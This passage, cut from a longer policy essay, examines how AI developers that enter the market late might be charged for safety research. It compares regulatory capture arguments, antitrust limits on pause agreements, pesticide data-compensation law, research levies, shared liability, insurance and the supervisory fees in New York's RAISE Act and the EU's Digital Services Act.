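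Neighbours who share a wall have a joint duty to maintain it, but each developer has a separate duty to make its own model safe. A restaurant that follows another restaurant's published hygiene method owes its customers safe food, but few people would say it also owes the other restaurant half the cost of developing the method.

The objection is more persuasive for research that nobody has done yet. If the law requires every developer to use the best available tests, somebody has to keep improving them, and leaders will have less reason to do so if they always have to fund the work alone. That is a good reason to share the cost of future research. It does not show that late entrants owe the leaders a debt, because a company that uses a test only because the law requires it has not willingly accepted a benefit in Simmons's sense. Lawmakers who wanted to charge late entrants would have to defend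 the charge as they would a tax, by showing that the research is worth paying for and that the shares are fair.

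## Would binding late entrants protect the incumbents from competition?

Holding late entrants to the leaders' safety rules, or charging them for research, would make it more expensive to compete with the leaders. Critics of AI regulation suspect this is why some leading developers ask for rules.

### How a company can gain from a rule that binds it

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a company might welcome a cost that it also has to pay. If the cost hits its rivals harder, they raise their prices or sell less, and the company can then charge more or take some of their customers. The company benefits if this brings in more than it pays. This can work without bankrupting the rivals, and the company doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war.

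Fixed compliance costs can protect incumbents from competition. Suppose, for illustration, that a law made every developer spend $10 million a year on audits and reports. That would be 20 per cent of revenue for a newcomer earning $50 million a year, and 0.02 per cent for a leader earning $50 billion. If the newcomer had been making a profit of $7.5 million, it would now lose $2.5 million. The leader could recover its $10 million by raising prices 0.02 per cent, provided no customers left. It could also recover the money by taking half of the newcomer's sales, if it kept 40 cents of each extra dollar.

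But not all late entrants are small. One with revenue of $800 million would pay 1.25 per cent of that revenue, which is unlikely to drive it out of the market. A revenue floor protects the smallest companies. If the duty began at California's threshold of $500 million, no covered developer would pay more than 2 per cent.

Measuring the burden against revenue can also overstate it for a start-up with rich investors. A company with about $17 million of annual revenue and $333 million of AI spending could fall just inside the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. The $10 million duty would equal about 60 per cent of its revenue but add only 3 per cent to its spending.

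Some duties would burden the leaders more than their followers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. The wait would take almost nothing from a late entrant whose models do little of that work, and would give it time to catch up.

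### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape their own regulation to serve their interests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the Trump administration on AI, accused Anthropic of it in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

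A year later Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill for treating models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He wrote that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily.

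The venture investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), drawing a comparison with Prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction, and bootleggers profited from it. In AI, he argued, the bootleggers are chief executives who would gain from a government-approved cartel protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. In October 2023, Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was publishing the weights of its models. Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to worry about fixed costs, because giving their models away may leave them little revenue to cover those costs.

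Cory Doctorow, a writer who campaigns against monopolies, reached a similar conclusion from the left. In a 2019 essay for *The Economist*, he argued that expensive legal duties can strengthen big technology companies because only the biggest can afford them. He preferred measures that make it easier for rivals to compete. Doctorow was writing about online platforms, but the argument about fixed costs is the same.

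Those who drafted the thresholds reply that start-ups are exempt. In Representative Jay Obernolte's press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin argues that tying coverage to large research budgets lets smaller companies spend their time on technology instead of paperwork. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told critics in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone in the industry.

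This reply answers much of Sacks's objection. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describes the draft as a translation of the company's June framework. If the draft keeps the framework's financial test, it would exempt most of Silicon Valley, which is far below the required revenue or research spending. But the hundredfold gap in compute is weak evidence that the smaller models are safe. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today will take 10^25 in two years.

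Sacks may still be right that the rules will spread. A later Congress could lower the financial floor, and companies that had already paid to comply would have less reason to object.

Some safety campaigners accuse Anthropic of a different kind of capture. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the draft protects Anthropic from the government by overriding state laws and offering little enforcement in return. The same post quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who objects that the government would not license the auditors. He expects unlicensed auditors to compete for the labs' business by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

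Both sides have interests here. Sacks and Andreessen have invested in start-ups, and Anthropic would be bound by its own bill. But their motives matter less than a rule's effects. A weak audit would do little to keep newcomers out or to improve safety.

### Evidence from privacy law and French labour law

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of almost every size. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and counted the outside technology companies they used, for example to place advertisements or measure traffic. One week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers. They were more likely to drop small ones, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share relative to other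 suppliers. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, though it persisted among advertising suppliers.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave, and that the number of new apps then fell by half.

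The app figures probably overstate what a similar rule would do to frontier AI. Many apps cost very little to make, so even a small legal cost can exceed what they earn. A developer that has spent tens of millions of dollars on a model is less likely to abandon it over an audit.

Even with a size exemption, small developers could lose customers who trust larger firms more to comply. In the website study, sites may have kept the big suppliers for this reason. A bank choosing an AI model might likewise insist on a developer with an audited safety framework, and a small developer without one would lose the sale even though the law exempted it. A cheap voluntary audit could help small developers compete for such customers.

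Economists often study the effects of size-based rules in France, where companies with 50 or more employees have extra duties, such as setting up a works council. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). Many firms had just under 50 employees, and the number of firms dropped sharply at 50. They compared this pattern with a model of how firms would grow without the threshold, and estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

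Small firms gained most from the French rules, workers lost most, and large firms lost somewhat less. This is the opposite of what critics of AI rules fear, because the French duties applied only to firms above a certain size. The damage came partly from productive firms that stayed small to avoid them.

An AI developer would have little reason to hold down its revenue in the same way. Suppose the $10 million duty begins at $500 million of revenue and a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit. Crossing the threshold would leave it worse off only if its revenue ended up between $500 million and $550 million.

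Holding down compute would be much easier. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP but used 0.99 × 10^26 instead would lose about 0.018 units, or 12 days of progress at the frontier's pace. Even if extra compute helped three times as much as they estimated, the developer would lose only about five weeks. A burdensome duty that started at exactly 10^26 FLOP would therefore probably lead to a cluster of models trained with just under that amount.

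The French estimate of lost output doesn't apply to AI, because it depends on thousands of firms hiring from the same pool of workers.

### When safety cooperation becomes collusion

Developers could also agree on safety rules among themselves, but competition law limits what competitors may agree on. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever the justification.

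An agreement to pause development could fall into this second group, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a company that pauses alone is legally safe because there is no agreement. Anthropic, for example, said in November that it had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. A formal pact would be much riskier. If each lab instead signed a separate contract with an outside auditor that could trigger pauses, the arrangement would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. The features that make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement.

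The companies might lose even under the rule of reason, despite having a good safety justification. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by telling the US Supreme Court that bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

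Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They filed the case on 18 September, six days after Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged coordination.

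Officials have been sceptical of the companies' request for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies fear an exemption would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

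Sharing technical warnings carries the least antitrust risk of any kind of cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A warning about a jailbreak or a stolen password is much more like those exchanges than a discussion of release dates is. Joint testing can also be lawful. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, though Felstead suggests they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators.

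Charging newcomers carries an antitrust risk. The Associated Press's rules once let a member newspaper object when a local competitor applied to join. The applicant then had to pay a large fee and win a majority vote of the members. The Supreme Court ruled in 1945 that these rules broke the Sherman Act. Leading developers that jointly charged late entrants for safety research could face a similar complaint, especially if the fee was higher for close rivals or had little to do with the cost of the research.

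European law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU bans agreements that restrict competition, but allows some that benefit consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary. The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts concludes that AI companies may be able to discuss common safety standards if the standards don't stop others from entering the market or growing. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a technical standard is normally acceptable if anyone affected can help write it, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access is on fair terms. A private agreement that forced every late entrant to meet the leaders' standard would fail the condition that compliance be voluntary, and would need a fuller defence.

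In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It did not object to their agreeing on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. Similarly, AI developers could probably agree on a common test. A pacing agreement would be harder to defend because, like the carmakers' agreement on exhaust cleaning, it limits technical development, although it would hold back something dangerous rather than something that protected the public.

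The table lists the main American proposals for reducing this uncertainty. Most come from *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026).

| Proposal | What it would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives joint research the rule of reason and limits damages | Extend that protection to temporary limits on output that respond to a specific danger | Courts could still find a pause unlawful |
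| Copy the antitrust exemption in the 2015 cybersecurity law | Protect the exchange of information about dangerous models | Agreements on pace |
| Issue new guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC | Explain which kinds of cooperation officials accept | Private plaintiffs and states could still sue |
| Ask the Justice Department for a business review | Give companies an official view of one specific plan | The same lawsuits, and any other plan |
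| Require developers by law to stop at set danger levels | Replace the agreement with a legal duty | Who sets the levels, and how |

A legal duty would solve the antitrust problem most completely, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. It could also bind late entrants that would never join a voluntary pact. The leaders would no longer decide who takes part or on what terms, though they could still lobby over the details.

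### What happens when a dangerous model's maker is poor

Instead of new rules, Sacks relies heavily on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. In a September 2026 post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told the leading developers that liability already gives them a reason to be careful. He also objected to their evaluators policing competitors that are not at the frontier.

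Liability gives a poor company much less reason to be careful than it gives a rich one. A company cannot pay more than it has, so it ignores any harm beyond that, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer with $50 million has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the developer expects to lose only $500,000, because bankruptcy caps its loss at $50 million. It would therefore refuse to pay $2 million a year for a safeguard that removed the risk. A developer with $50 billion would expect to lose the full $10 million, so it would buy the safeguard.

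So the companies that a size exemption spares are also the ones that lawsuits deter least. Most small developers' models can't do much harm, but this combination matters a great deal if a small developer catches up cheaply with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the developer couldn't pay for the damage.

Lawmakers could exempt small companies from the yearly paperwork but still require a cheap screening test before release. If the test cost $200,000, the newcomer with $50 million of revenue would spend 0.4 per cent of its revenue on it, compared with 20 per cent for the full $10 million duty. Safeguards for a model that failed could cost far more than the test, so the rule might still stop a company that couldn't afford them from releasing a dangerous model.

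The test could become a barrier if the leaders wrote it, since they could choose questions that their own models handle well or methods that only a large staff could run. Government testers such as AISI and CAISI would be better placed to write it and could offer it free.

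## How could late entrants be charged a fair share?

American or European law has made companies in several industries share costs with their competitors. Pesticide makers pay for a rival's safety data, gas pipeline companies paid for research, nuclear plant operators would pay for an accident at someone else's plant, and large online platforms pay for their regulator.

Late entrants in AI probably owe nothing for research that others chose to give away, but lawmakers could still charge them, much as they impose a tax, for safety work the industry needs. The amount a late entrant paid would depend largely on the *key*, the rule for dividing the total cost among the companies.

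### Paying for a rival's safety data

Before a company can sell a pesticide in the United States, it must give the Environmental Protection Agency studies of the product's effects on health and the environment. A competitor that wants to sell the same chemical would learn little by repeating these studies. Since 1978, the federal pesticide law has let such competitors rely on the original maker's studies if they offer to pay.

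Whether a competitor has to pay depends on the age of the data. For ten years after a new pesticide's first registration, nobody else may use the maker's data without its permission, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware explained in *Chevron Chemical Co. v. Costle* (1980). From then until fifteen years after the maker submitted the data, competitors can use them if they offer to pay. After that, competitors can use the data without paying.

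Suppose a company submitted its studies in 2000 and the EPA registered the pesticide in 2002. A competitor would need the company's permission to use the studies until 2012, and could then use them until 2015 by offering to pay. According to the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual Chapter 10* (2021), the company can extend its exclusive period by one year for every three minor uses it adds to the registration, up to three years. In this example, a full extension would last until 2015 and leave no period of paid use.

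Once the competitor makes an offer, the EPA can consider the data without waiting for the companies to agree on a price. The agency used to set the price itself. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Thomas v. Union Carbide*, the 1978 amendments replaced this with negotiation and, if that fails, binding arbitration. Courts can review an arbitrator's decision only for fraud or misrepresentation.

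The Supreme Court upheld the arbitration scheme in July 1985 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agric. Prods. Co*, 1985). A federal court later held that a company can enforce an arbitrator's award against a competitor that used the company's data (Environmental Law Reporter, *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C*, 2002).

Original makers disliked the arrangement. Mobay Chemical sued over the EPA's use of its data for competitors and over rules that could disclose its trade secrets. In *Mobay Chemical Corp. v. Costle* (1981), the federal district court for western Pennsylvania called the company's complaints understandable and thought a better compromise was possible, but refused to block the law.

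The EU's chemicals law, REACH, takes a similar approach. Companies that register the same substance must share the results of tests on vertebrate animals and try to agree on how to divide the cost fairly.

A data-compensation law for AI would need a requirement similar to pesticide registration. American developers do not have to prove that a model is safe before they sell it, so a late entrant has no need to cite anyone's data. Suppose a regulator required developers to prove that their tests could detect whether a model helps with biological weapons. An early developer might have run a human uplift study showing that a cheap set of questions predicts how much a model helps people in a laboratory. A late entrant could cite that study, offer to pay part of its cost, and run only the questions on its own model.

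The late entrant couldn't reuse as much of another company's evidence as a generic pesticide maker can. A generic pesticide contains the same active ingredient as the original, so the EPA can learn most of what it needs to know from studies of the original. Two AI models with the same benchmark scores may respond quite differently to the same jailbreak. The late entrant could therefore rely on another company's evidence that a test works, but not on that company's test results. A company that modifies an open-weight model is closer to a generic pesticide maker because it starts with the same weights, but its changes might add a dangerous skill or remove a safeguard.

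Lawmakers should not copy the ten years of exclusive use. Late entrants trail the leaders by months, so a ten-year monopoly on a safety test would keep every late entrant from using it for the test's whole useful life. The rule that an offer to pay is enough would be more useful, because a late entrant could start using the evidence immediately, while the companies argued about the amount.

But a small company would have to release its model without knowing how much it owed. American pesticide law has no formula for the price, and an arbitrator might choose a sum the company could not pay.

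### What an entrant might owe

Suppose two early developers have each spent $150 million on safety tests and the studies behind them, $300 million in total. New models make old tests less useful, so the value of this work falls by $60 million a year and reaches zero after five years. A late entrant joins after two years, when $180 million of value remains.

If the three companies share that value equally, the entrant pays $60 million and each early developer gets $30 million back, so each of the three bears $60 million. If they divide it by revenue and the entrant earns 10 per cent of their combined revenue, it pays $18 million. The entrant therefore pays more than three times as much under an equal split. An equal share also depends on the number of companies, and with ten developers it would fall to $18 million.

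How long the research is assumed to stay useful can matter just as much. If the tests lost all their value in two years, the entrant would owe nothing. If they lasted ten years, $240 million of their value would remain, and the entrant's equal third would be $80 million. Nobody has good evidence on how quickly safety research loses its value, and the rate surely depends on the kind of research. A list of known jailbreaks may be useless in a year, while a method like constitutional AI can last much longer.

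An entrant that arrives sooner pays more. If it arrived after six months, $270 million would remain and an equal third would be $90 million. This seems fair to the early developers because they would have had less time to profit from being first.

The entrant may also have published useful research of its own. The fairest way to give it credit is to put everybody's research into one pool, work out the entrant's share of the pool, and subtract what the entrant has already contributed:

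payment = s × (R + E) − E

Here, s is the entrant's share under the key, R is the remaining value of the early developers' research, and E is the remaining value of the entrant's research.

| Remaining value of the entrant's research (E) | Payment with an equal third | Payment with a 10% revenue share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $18 million |
| $20 million | $47 million | Nothing |
| $90 million | Nothing | Receives $63 million |

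Each dollar of credited research reduces the entrant's payment by 67 cents if it owes an equal third of the costs, and by 90 cents if it owes a 10 per cent share based on revenue. The reduction is less than a dollar because the entrant bears its share of the cost of its own research.

The early developers would probably refuse to pay the entrant $63 million, especially for research they never asked for. A scheme could rule out refunds, but an entrant with a 10 per cent share would then get no credit for any research beyond the first $20 million.

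Companies on both sides could manipulate these sums. The early developers would want to count as much of their spending as possible. Human feedback, for example, improved their products as well as their models' safety, and an arbitrator would have to decide how much of it to count. If they got $100 million of ordinary product development counted, $60 million would remain in the total after two years, and the entrant's equal third would rise by $20 million.

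Equal shares encourage companies to join as one. If two entrants arrived together, there would be four developers, and the two entrants would owe $45 million each, or $90 million in total. If they joined through a shared subsidiary, it would owe only $60 million. Counting affiliates separately would prevent this, but it would also charge a conglomerate twice for two labs that really work together.

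With a revenue key, a company can lower its payment by selling AI as part of another product. Suppose the three developers earn $10 billion from AI, including $1 billion for the entrant. If the entrant records half of its AI revenue as sales of office software, its share falls from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent, and its payment falls to $9.5 million. Start-ups with one product would find this much harder than companies like Google or Microsoft.

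An entrant could also game the credit by relabelling routine work as research. With a 10 per cent revenue share, it could avoid the whole payment by getting just $20 million of ordinary testing accepted. Credit should therefore go only to research that other developers use or that a regulator judges useful, although rivals would have a reason to deny using it.

### A levy for shared research

A levy avoids some of these arguments because it pays for future research, so nobody has to put a value on old work or establish who used it.

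A levy of this kind funded the Gas Research Institute, an American nonprofit. With the federal regulator's approval, interstate pipelines added a small surcharge to their rates for carrying gas and passed the money to the institute. Gas customers paid for the research, and the industry could use the results.

The surcharge became hard to maintain when the government opened the gas market to more competition. Pipelines that collected it risked losing customers to those that did not, and large gas users objected to paying it. The regulator eventually phased out the compulsory surcharge.

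A levy on AI developers would have the same weakness if it covered only some competitors. If it applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the leaders would have to raise prices or accept lower profits, while a follower below the threshold could use the same research and pay nothing.

Anthropic has suggested pooled funding for outside evaluators, possibly through a common industry fund, mainly to keep evaluators independent of the developers they assess. It also suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. A common fund would make random assignment easier, because no evaluator would have to negotiate its fee with the company it judges. Anthropic does not specify how the developers would divide the cost.

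A fund could charge companies a percentage of their revenue. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes such a royalty for a different purpose. A public trust would control the data that companies use to train AI and license it for a percentage of the revenue from the models. The royalties would support the artists, writers and websites whose work went into the data. The paper cites as a precedent Canada's levy on blank cassettes and CDs, which goes to musicians and other artists. A royalty increases automatically if AI revenue grows, and it could start immediately because AI companies already have considerable revenue.

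The royalty relies on the trust's power to refuse access to data. A safety fund could not withhold published papers, so a safety levy would have to be compulsory.

Late entrants fare very differently depending on the key. The table divides a hypothetical research fund of $20 million a year among the four companies from the comparison of laws. The Newcomer has a very large model but earns $10 million a year, while the Follower earns $800 million with a much smaller one.

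| Key | Leader | Newcomer | Follower | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| AI revenue | $19.2 million | $10,000 | $770,000 | $29,000 |
| AI spending | $17.3 million | $2.3 million | $350,000 | $23,000 |
| Training compute | $14.1 million | $5.6 million | $230,000 | $28,000 |

Equal shares would take half of the Newcomer's revenue and a sixth of the Modifier's. A compute key would take more than half of the Newcomer's revenue but only about 0.03 per cent of the Follower's. The revenue key would take just under 0.1 per cent of everybody's revenue. It is the easiest of the four to afford, but the Newcomer would pay almost nothing, even though it spends $2 billion a year on AI and could easily pay more.

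Spending is probably a better measure of what a well-funded start-up can afford. But a company could reduce its share by reclassifying research staff as product engineers, or by buying a finished model from a supplier that the levy did not cover. Basing shares on compute would reward developers for training more efficiently, which does not make their models safer. It would also reward them for distilling a rival's model or leaving failed training runs out of their totals.

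Lawmakers could combine the keys, for example by basing half the levy on revenue and half on spending. The Newcomer would then pay about $1.2 million and the Follower about $560,000. Combining keys makes each trick less profitable but gives companies more figures to dispute.

A levy does not guarantee more safety research. The Leader might cut $19 million from its own safety team and treat the levy as a replacement. It might also persuade the fund to support research that suits its own models. The fund would reduce both problems by directing its money toward work that companies have little reason to do themselves, such as studying risks from many AI systems interacting. It could also reserve some money for approaches its largest contributors do not favour.

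### Sharing the cost of a disaster

The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, makes reactor operators share losses that none of them could easily pay alone. Each operator of a large reactor buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the operators of all large reactors have to contribute, up to a limit for each reactor. Nobody pays these charges until an accident has happened. The operator of a new reactor can be charged as much as the operator of an old one.

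In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes a similar duty for frontier AI companies, which he calls shared residual liability. If one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies would pay the rest. He takes the idea from the state associations that use money from the remaining insurers to protect customers when an insurance company fails.

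Each company's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating this risk with a formula that includes compute and AI revenue, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects American bank deposits, charges banks according to their finances and risks. He expects companies to watch each other more closely if they have to pay for each other's disasters. They might also share safety methods more freely or form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), as many large American law firms have done.

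The developer with $50 million from the earlier example would not pay $2 million a year for a safeguard against a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage. Under shared liability, the other companies would have to pay the remaining $950 million if the damage occurred, an expected loss of $9.5 million a year, so they would gain by buying the safeguard for the developer.

If five other companies had equal shares, each would expect to lose $1.9 million a year. None would pay the full $2 million alone, but any two would benefit from splitting it. Each might still delay in the hope that others would pay, as in the earlier example of five developers and one research programme.

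Shared liability could therefore improve safety while increasing the leaders' burden. The poor developer's incentive would not change, since it would still lose no more than its $50 million. The leaders would pay for either its safeguard or its disaster. They would also have a strong reason to keep poor companies out of the market, though competition law limits how far they could do that together.

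Friedman's risk formula could also undercharge late entrants. A developer that caught up cheaply would have low compute and perhaps low revenue, so its share might be small even if its model was dangerous and had weak safeguards. Test results and the quality of a company's safeguards would measure risk better but would be harder to standardise.

Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If an engineered disease did that much damage, the whole industry might be unable to pay for it, whatever formula developers used to split the cost.

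Compulsory insurance would make the company that creates the risk pay more of the cost, and pay it before an accident. In the same example, a fair premium would be 1 per cent of $1 billion, or $10 million a year, ignoring the insurer's expenses. The poor developer could avoid that premium by spending $2 million on the safeguard. A rich developer with the same model would face the same premium, so the requirement would correct the difference in incentives that bankruptcy creates.

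Insurance can also make companies more careless, because somebody else pays for the damage. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer does more to reduce risk than the coverage does to increase it. Insurers can do this by charging safer companies less, making companies pay part of each loss, inspecting their conduct, and refusing to cover careless ones. Some also pay for safety research. But insurers have at times charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged them to complete checklists instead of reducing risk.

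Trout therefore proposes requiring major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies often exclude, but not against everyday errors. The law would encourage them to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, so that insurers could not compete by lowering their standards. It would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer using one would still bear its own risk. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in more AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research.

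A mutual insurer could be a good way to charge late entrants for research. If it funded better tests from its members' premiums, a late entrant would start contributing when it joined and would benefit from lower risks. Nobody would need to work out what earlier members had spent. But Trout has a few major developers in mind, and a mutual limited to them would not cover the Follower. If it admitted late entrants, its existing members would be setting prices for their new competitors.

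Insurers would struggle to set a price in any case, because they have no past AI catastrophe to learn from. If the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the fair premium could be anywhere from $1 million to $50 million. A $1 million premium would give the developer in the example no reason to buy its $2 million safeguard, and a $50 million premium would take everything it has.

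### Fees that pay for the regulator

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of what it costs the state's new oversight office to administer the law. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have paid and filed a statement naming the company's owners and contacts.

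The law does not define "pro rata". Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and supervises two companies, one earning $20 billion and the other $600 million. Equal shares would be $2.5 million each. If the office divided its costs in proportion to revenue, the larger company would pay about $4.85 million and the smaller one about $150,000. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the department can presumably choose how to divide the costs.

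Most late entrants would pay nothing under any key, because the Newcomer, the Follower and the Modifier do not meet the law's definition of a large frontier developer. The fee would therefore add to the imbalance the leaders complain about, though the sums would probably be small for them.

The European Union has charged a comparable fee since 2023. Under its Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with very many users and charges their owners for the work. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the total for 2025 as €54.8 million. There were 24 such services at the end of that year, so the average was about €2.3 million.

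The Commission collects the money a year in advance, based on a forecast. It expected to need €58.2 million for 2025 but spent €42.6 million, mainly because it hired staff later and had lower operating costs than planned. It will take the surplus of €15.7 million into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. A company whose first fee is for 2027 could therefore benefit from money that earlier payers contributed.

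The fee depends on a service's average number of monthly users in the EU but, according to Euronews (2025), cannot exceed 0.05 per cent of the provider's worldwide profit in the previous year. A company without a profit therefore pays nothing, however many users it has. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Snapchat and Pinterest had been unprofitable the year before, and that Snapchat's owner confirmed it would pay no fee. According to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*, Meta complained that some companies paid nothing while others had to pay a disproportionate share.

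To illustrate the complaint, suppose supervision costs €10 million and two platforms have 100 million users each. One makes a profit of €40 billion and the other makes a loss. Each should pay €5 million if the fee is split by number of users. But the loss-making platform pays nothing because of the profit ceiling, so the profitable one pays the full €10 million if the regulator still has to recover all its costs.

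A fee ceiling based on profit would work badly for AI. If the Follower made a profit of $100 million, its fee could not exceed $50,000. Some leading developers may lose money for years while earning billions in revenue, and they would pay nothing, whereas Google would pay because of its advertising profits. A ceiling based on revenue would protect small companies without exempting large ones that choose to spend everything they earn.

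Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees for 2023 (Court of Justice of the EU, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). The General Court found no error in the obligation to pay, and it kept the annulled decisions in force temporarily so that the Commission would not have to return the money while it corrected its procedure.

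The dispute concerned how the Commission counted users. Platforms had used different methods, and some had asked the Commission to keep theirs confidential. The Commission therefore estimated the numbers itself, using one method for all platforms and data from the outside companies SensorTower and Similarweb. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method. A fee that depends on relative size needs comparable figures. But the Commission had put the method in an annex to each company's bill, when the law required a general regulation that member states' experts and the European Parliament could scrutinise.

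The Commission argued that a detailed regulation might need updating every year, but the Court was not persuaded. The Court did not decide TikTok's other objections, including those to the profit ceiling. Both rulings were under appeal when the Commission reported at the end of March 2026, and there were eleven cases about the fee in total. In the newer cases, companies object to how the Commission counts users and calculates profit for a whole corporate group, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

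New York could avoid some of this trouble by defining its key in a formal rule before sending out any bills. The definition would need to be detailed, because a term like "AI revenue" can include or leave out an AI assistant that comes free with office software. Companies would still sue if the sums were large enough, but the office would not have to defend a method it had invented after the law took effect.

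Supervision fees can pay for more than salaries. The Commission's costs for 2025 included €9.6 million for outside expertise and other help with supervision, including work on recommendation algorithms and the protection of minors. An AI regulator could use part of its fee for shared safety research, such as writing a screening test and offering it free to every developer, including late entrants too small to owe the fee.

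### Would charging slow the spread of safety knowledge?

Any price for using a safety method will discourage some companies that would otherwise have adopted it.

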